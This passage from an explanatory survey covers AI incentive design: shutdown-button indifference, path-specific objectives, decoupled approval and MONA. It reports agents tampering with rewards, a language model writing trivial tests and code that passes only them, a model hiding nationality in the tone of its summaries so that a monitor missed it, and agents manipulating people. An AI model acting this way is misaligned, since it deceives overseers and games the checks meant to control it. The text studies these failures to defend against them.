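The main concern about this proposal is that it is not reflectively stable, meaning that an agent built this way may want to turn itself into a different kind of agent. Early on, it models B as coming from its present probabilities, independently of anything it learns later, so it regards a future self that revises those probabilities as mistaken. The coin game shows this problem if the agent sets the button by intervention. Before the toss, it scores the plan of always making paperclips at 1.5 and the plan of following the coin at 1.25. If it can't edit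 itself, it would follow the coin after seeing it, but if it can edit itself before the toss, it will remove its ability to do so. According to the commenter who devised the coin game, Taylor also had a version that responds to signs of an approaching press. That version has the same kind of inconsistency.

### Observing a press and setting one

Three years after Armstrong's note, a commenter objected that the method is vulnerable to the improbability drive. The agent cannot change the weights on "pressed" and "not pressed", but it can control what a press is evidence of, for example by pressing the button only when it has lost a lottery.

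A comment under *Double indifference is better indifference* gives a simple numerical example. An agent makes paperclips by default, and a button switches its goal to staples. The agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with each number equally likely, and then decides whether to press the button. It makes one object per unit. The objective gives equal weight to the agent's average output when it presses the button and its average output when it doesn't. The agent scores highest if it presses only when it receives 10 units. Its output then averages 10 with a press and 5 without, for a score of 7.5. Its overall average is still 5.5 objects, the same as without this plan.

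Setting the button by intervention removes the advantage, because the material then averages 5.5 under either setting. The commenter knew of no other remedy. Taylor's formula already contains do(B = b), so the objection doesn't apply to it. Armstrong describes his method as cutting B off from A in the causal diagram, which sounds like an intervention, but the method still conditions the outcome on B, so the later objection applies.

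The remedy has a drawback, which the post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* described in May 2016. The post imitates the intervention with a hidden mechanism that, on rare occasions, blocks the button or pushes it down regardless of what anyone does. The agent cares only about those occasions, so it has no reason to touch the button. It sensibly gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it learns which goal it will have. The construction becomes a variant of utility indifference if nearly all the weight is on the blocked button, and the causal version of Taylor's approach if the weights match the real chance of a press.

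One of the two problems is that, like Armstrong's corrected agent, this agent accepts bad bets. It treats the state of the button as unrelated to whether anyone wants to press it, so it may bet against a press while someone is walking over to press it. This is the same failure as in the coin game, except that now another agent can exploit it.

The other problem is more serious. As with Armstrong's correction, the agent cares about worlds in which people have tried the button without success, and those people may then turn to other means, such as bombs. The agent does better in those worlds if it has already prevented this, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. An objective that protects the button thus gives the agent a reason to influence human behavior, which was one of the two things the 2016 paragraph was meant to protect. Designers could tell people not to use bombs when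 the button fails, but the post describes this as brittle and unrealistic. It attributes both problems to the agent's disregard for nearly everything that is likely to happen, and expresses doubt that any solution can do without the intervention.

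## Path-specific objectives and what they protect

Taylor's objective requires an agent to find a self-consistent pattern of behavior, and the agent can settle on one that includes tampering. Farquhar and colleagues also hold the protected variable fixed by intervention, but in their method the designers choose in advance the behavior that determines its value. Farquhar and colleagues also extend the calculation to agents that act many times, and ask what else must be true of a variable before an agent can safely ignore its effect on that variable.

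### Delicate state and control incentives

Designers who use path-specific objectives divide the environment into a robust part, for which they can write a reward, and a delicate part. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. To reward a recommender for leaving its users with good beliefs, designers would have to rank beliefs, which may be unethical even if they could agree on a ranking. The obstacle can also be legal, since a trading system that earns reward for moving an asset's price may be manipulating the market.

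The method also needs the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could gain or lose utility through its action's effect on that variable. The incentive exists if the expected utility of the agent's best action changes when the variable is given the value it would have had under another action. The cleaning robot's best action is to rewrite its program, which earns 9. If it had cleaned, the original program would still be running, and under that program rewriting earns 0. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the program.

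Designers can also use a causal diagram to rule out this incentive without knowing any payoffs. For a single decision, the incentive is possible if and only if the variable lies on a directed path from the action to the utility.

### Scoring an action against a default

A path-specific objective removes the paths through the delicate state from the calculation. The designers pick a default action ā, and Z_ā stands for the values that the delicate state Z would take under it. The score of an action a is

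score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where U(a, Z_ā) is the utility if the agent takes a while Z develops as it would have under ā. If the cleaning robot's default is to clean, Z is the original program and the robot compares 6 with 0. A rewritten program that gives 10 for everything never enters the calculation, so the self-confirming solution that troubled Taylor's objective disappears.

An action can also affect the delicate state indirectly over several steps, by changing the robust state first. The objective therefore cuts the arrows into the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. The rewards still depend on both parts of the state.

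Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā and tried all of them in a simulated recommender.

| Estimate | How it sets the delicate state | What the designers need | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | As it would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system | Preferences under random recommendations |
| Assumed drift | By a rule for how it changes | Knowledge of how it tends to change | Each user's favorite topic gains slightly at every step |
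| Frozen state | At its current or initial value | A state that changes little | Initial preferences |

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" describes the default policy as the most principled choice. Whichever estimate the designers use, it must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that dependence would restore the agent's incentive to influence the protected variable.

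### The person on the path

The first experiment is a small example in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, earning 0 + 10 = 10. The path-specific agent calculates with the person's position frozen at "on the path", so barging and then trying the short path would earn 0 + 0. It therefore takes the long path, which earns 1. A penalty of 11 for barging would also work here, by reducing the ordinary agent's total to −1. But path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

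The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the frozen position becomes "in the river" and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short path and earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, and refusing the short path would not help the person. However, if the agent could pull the person out, the objective would give it no reason to do so.

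### Preferences that drift anyway

The second experiment uses a recommender simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. A population of neural networks learns to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst, which favors networks whose users have become predictable.

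Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as robust, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyal users through good service. They replaced users' actual preferences with one of the three estimates in the score that decides which networks survive. Across 100 random seeds, all three estimates reduced the drift in preferences, and the default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the rate of change in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

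Preferences still drifted, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. The simulated preferences are unstable by construction, so removing the incentive to change them cannot stop them from changing.

A path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to change a user's opinions, but the system can still change them as a side effect. A comment under *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, illustrates this with a system that picks five posts and shows them one at a time until the user stops clicking. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on the first panda post with probability 40%, but if they do, they come to love pandas and click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five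 cat posts bring about 0.97. The path-specific objective calculates clicks as if the user's opinion of pandas stayed fixed, which lowers the panda figure to about 0.66, so the system shows cat posts. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the system would change them whatever it chose.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a 2020 paper, introduces a broader concept for this, the impact incentive. It covers both the variables an agent uses as a means and those its best behavior predictably affects as a side effect. The concept has its own graphical test, which designers could use to list the variables whose stability they need to check.

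Stability is difficult to check because one harmful example disproves it, and there seems to be no way to prove it. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for a reward program that engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. The assumption about political preferences is doubtful, because they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalizing, and a recommender could harm that user just by successfully recommending interesting content.

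### Variables that change together

Armstrong and Gorman raise a different objection, about how a system learns what would happen if the protected variable were held fixed. In their example, a mobile game picks an opponent for each new player to increase what the player then spends on weapons. The designers want to protect the player's ranking of the weapons. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashy and expensive, and players who lose to someone carrying it overrate it and buy it. If the system calculates with the original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whoever the opponent is, so it gains nothing by manipulating the ranking, as intended.

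The method can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. A player who loses to the mace overrates it, but also learns how to fight with one. The system must predict what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, and its data include no such player. Two models fit the data equally well. One attributes purchases to the ranking, and the method works if the system uses that model. The other attributes them to the skill, so the system predicts that the player would buy the mace anyway and keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

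More data may not help much, because the only players with both the new skill and the old ranking might be unusual, such as an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on those few players.

Researchers who developed the concept of control incentives agreed in the comments that an agent without one may still influence a variable as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable. He seems to be right, since the diagram for the mace game contains no control incentive over the ranking, yet the system may make the same choice as a manipulative one. An experiment that changed only the ranking, perhaps by telling some players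 that the weapons are equally good, could distinguish the two models.

When the system acts over more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the score. In the recommender, today's articles affect which users return tomorrow. The direct effect of this on tomorrow's clicks should count, but its effect on whose preferences the system shapes next should not. To calculate the score, designers may therefore have to treat the same user as returning when they count clicks and as staying away when they work out whose preferences are shaped, and no experiment can arrange both at once. In a simulation, they can run the same random events under each action and take each value from the appropriate run. Outside a simulation, they need assumptions about how the two hypothetical worlds are related.

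Farquhar and colleagues note that even inaccurate estimates remove the control incentive, as long as they leave no path from the action to the delicate state. That is true of the diagram, but in the mace game the unwanted behavior remains when the estimate is inaccurate.

### Choosing the default

Like the wristband robot's default policy, the default here is used only to define the score, and the agent need not follow it. But it still determines which effects count toward the score. If the designers of a teaching program froze students' interests, the program would gain nothing by making algebra interesting, even if students would later be grateful. The recommender's default policy, which is to recommend at random, also changes preferences, so it does not show what users would have liked without a recommender.

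*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that no choice of objective avoids this kind of trade-off entirely. It compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI system can change. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence itself. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy, and caps both the total difference and the change in any one step. The caps would also cover side effects, including the drift that remained in the recommender. But designers would have to decide how much change is too much, and the paper acknowledges that the right reference policy depends on cultural and developmental context.

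### Earlier defences against reward tampering

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older designs are versions of the same objective. One is the design of the agent that gathered diamonds in the grid world. That agent evaluated its plans with its current reward function, which amounts to freezing the delicate state. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, but they assume that the function cannot directly affect the rest of the world. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

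Another design applies the wristband robot's first remedy to the reward function. The agent uses the reward function that the user would have provided if the agent had followed a safe default policy. In the grid world, the safe policy is to visit the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. Unlike the frozen version, this agent can plan for corrections before they arrive. However, like the wristband remedy, this design may ignore what people actually do. It may also give the agent a reason to learn the user's wishes by unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation.

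*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes the default from the agent's own policy. The agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. Suppose tampering adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives. If the agent asked about the action it had just taken, the extra 100 would count in favor of tampering. With independent draws, the chance of receiving the extra 100 is the same whichever action the agent asks about, so it favors none of them. The guarantee fails if tampering raises the feedback for some actions more than for others.

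This was tested in a 3D world where agents collect apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
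| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on a reward it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from doing so. The approval signal was close to ideal, though, because it came from a network trained on the true rewards. Most of the improvement also came before decoupling was added. All four approval agents considered only the approval for their next action, which gave them no reason to set up future chances to tamper.

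### MONA and language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply that short-sightedness to language models in their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. This judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards.

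"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that a MONA agent has control incentives over its current state, reward and approval, but none over later states and rewards. It cites the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives in connection with this result. But MONA is not a path-specific objective, because it removes the incentive to influence anything in later steps, including things the designers want the agent to improve. It relies on the overseer to supply the useful foresight.

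In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it received less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The results cover ten random seeds for each method.

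In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that relies on cash flow can score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training exceeded that limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's barely changed.

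The incentive returned when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval for the summary. The trained model then learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone.

MONA also does not prevent manipulation that takes a single step. A model can still flatter a user, or mislead the person who rates its answer, within one reply. For a chatbot, MONA therefore does not protect much of the human behavior that the 2016 paragraph was meant to cover.

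Good approval may also be hard to obtain. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a third experiment from the MONA paper, a grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the published data, agents used this trick in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. MONA agents never used it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval signal with one learned by simple classifiers. The best such agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

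A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of a path-specific objective on a large language model, though one may exist. Related work documents the incentive or tries to limit the harm by other means. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a preference model, which scores a language model's responses, on 360 synthetic prompts. The preference model sometimes favored, though not strongly, a response that, for example, made a value judgement on the user's behalf over an available alternative. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what a system recommends, without any change to the system's objective.
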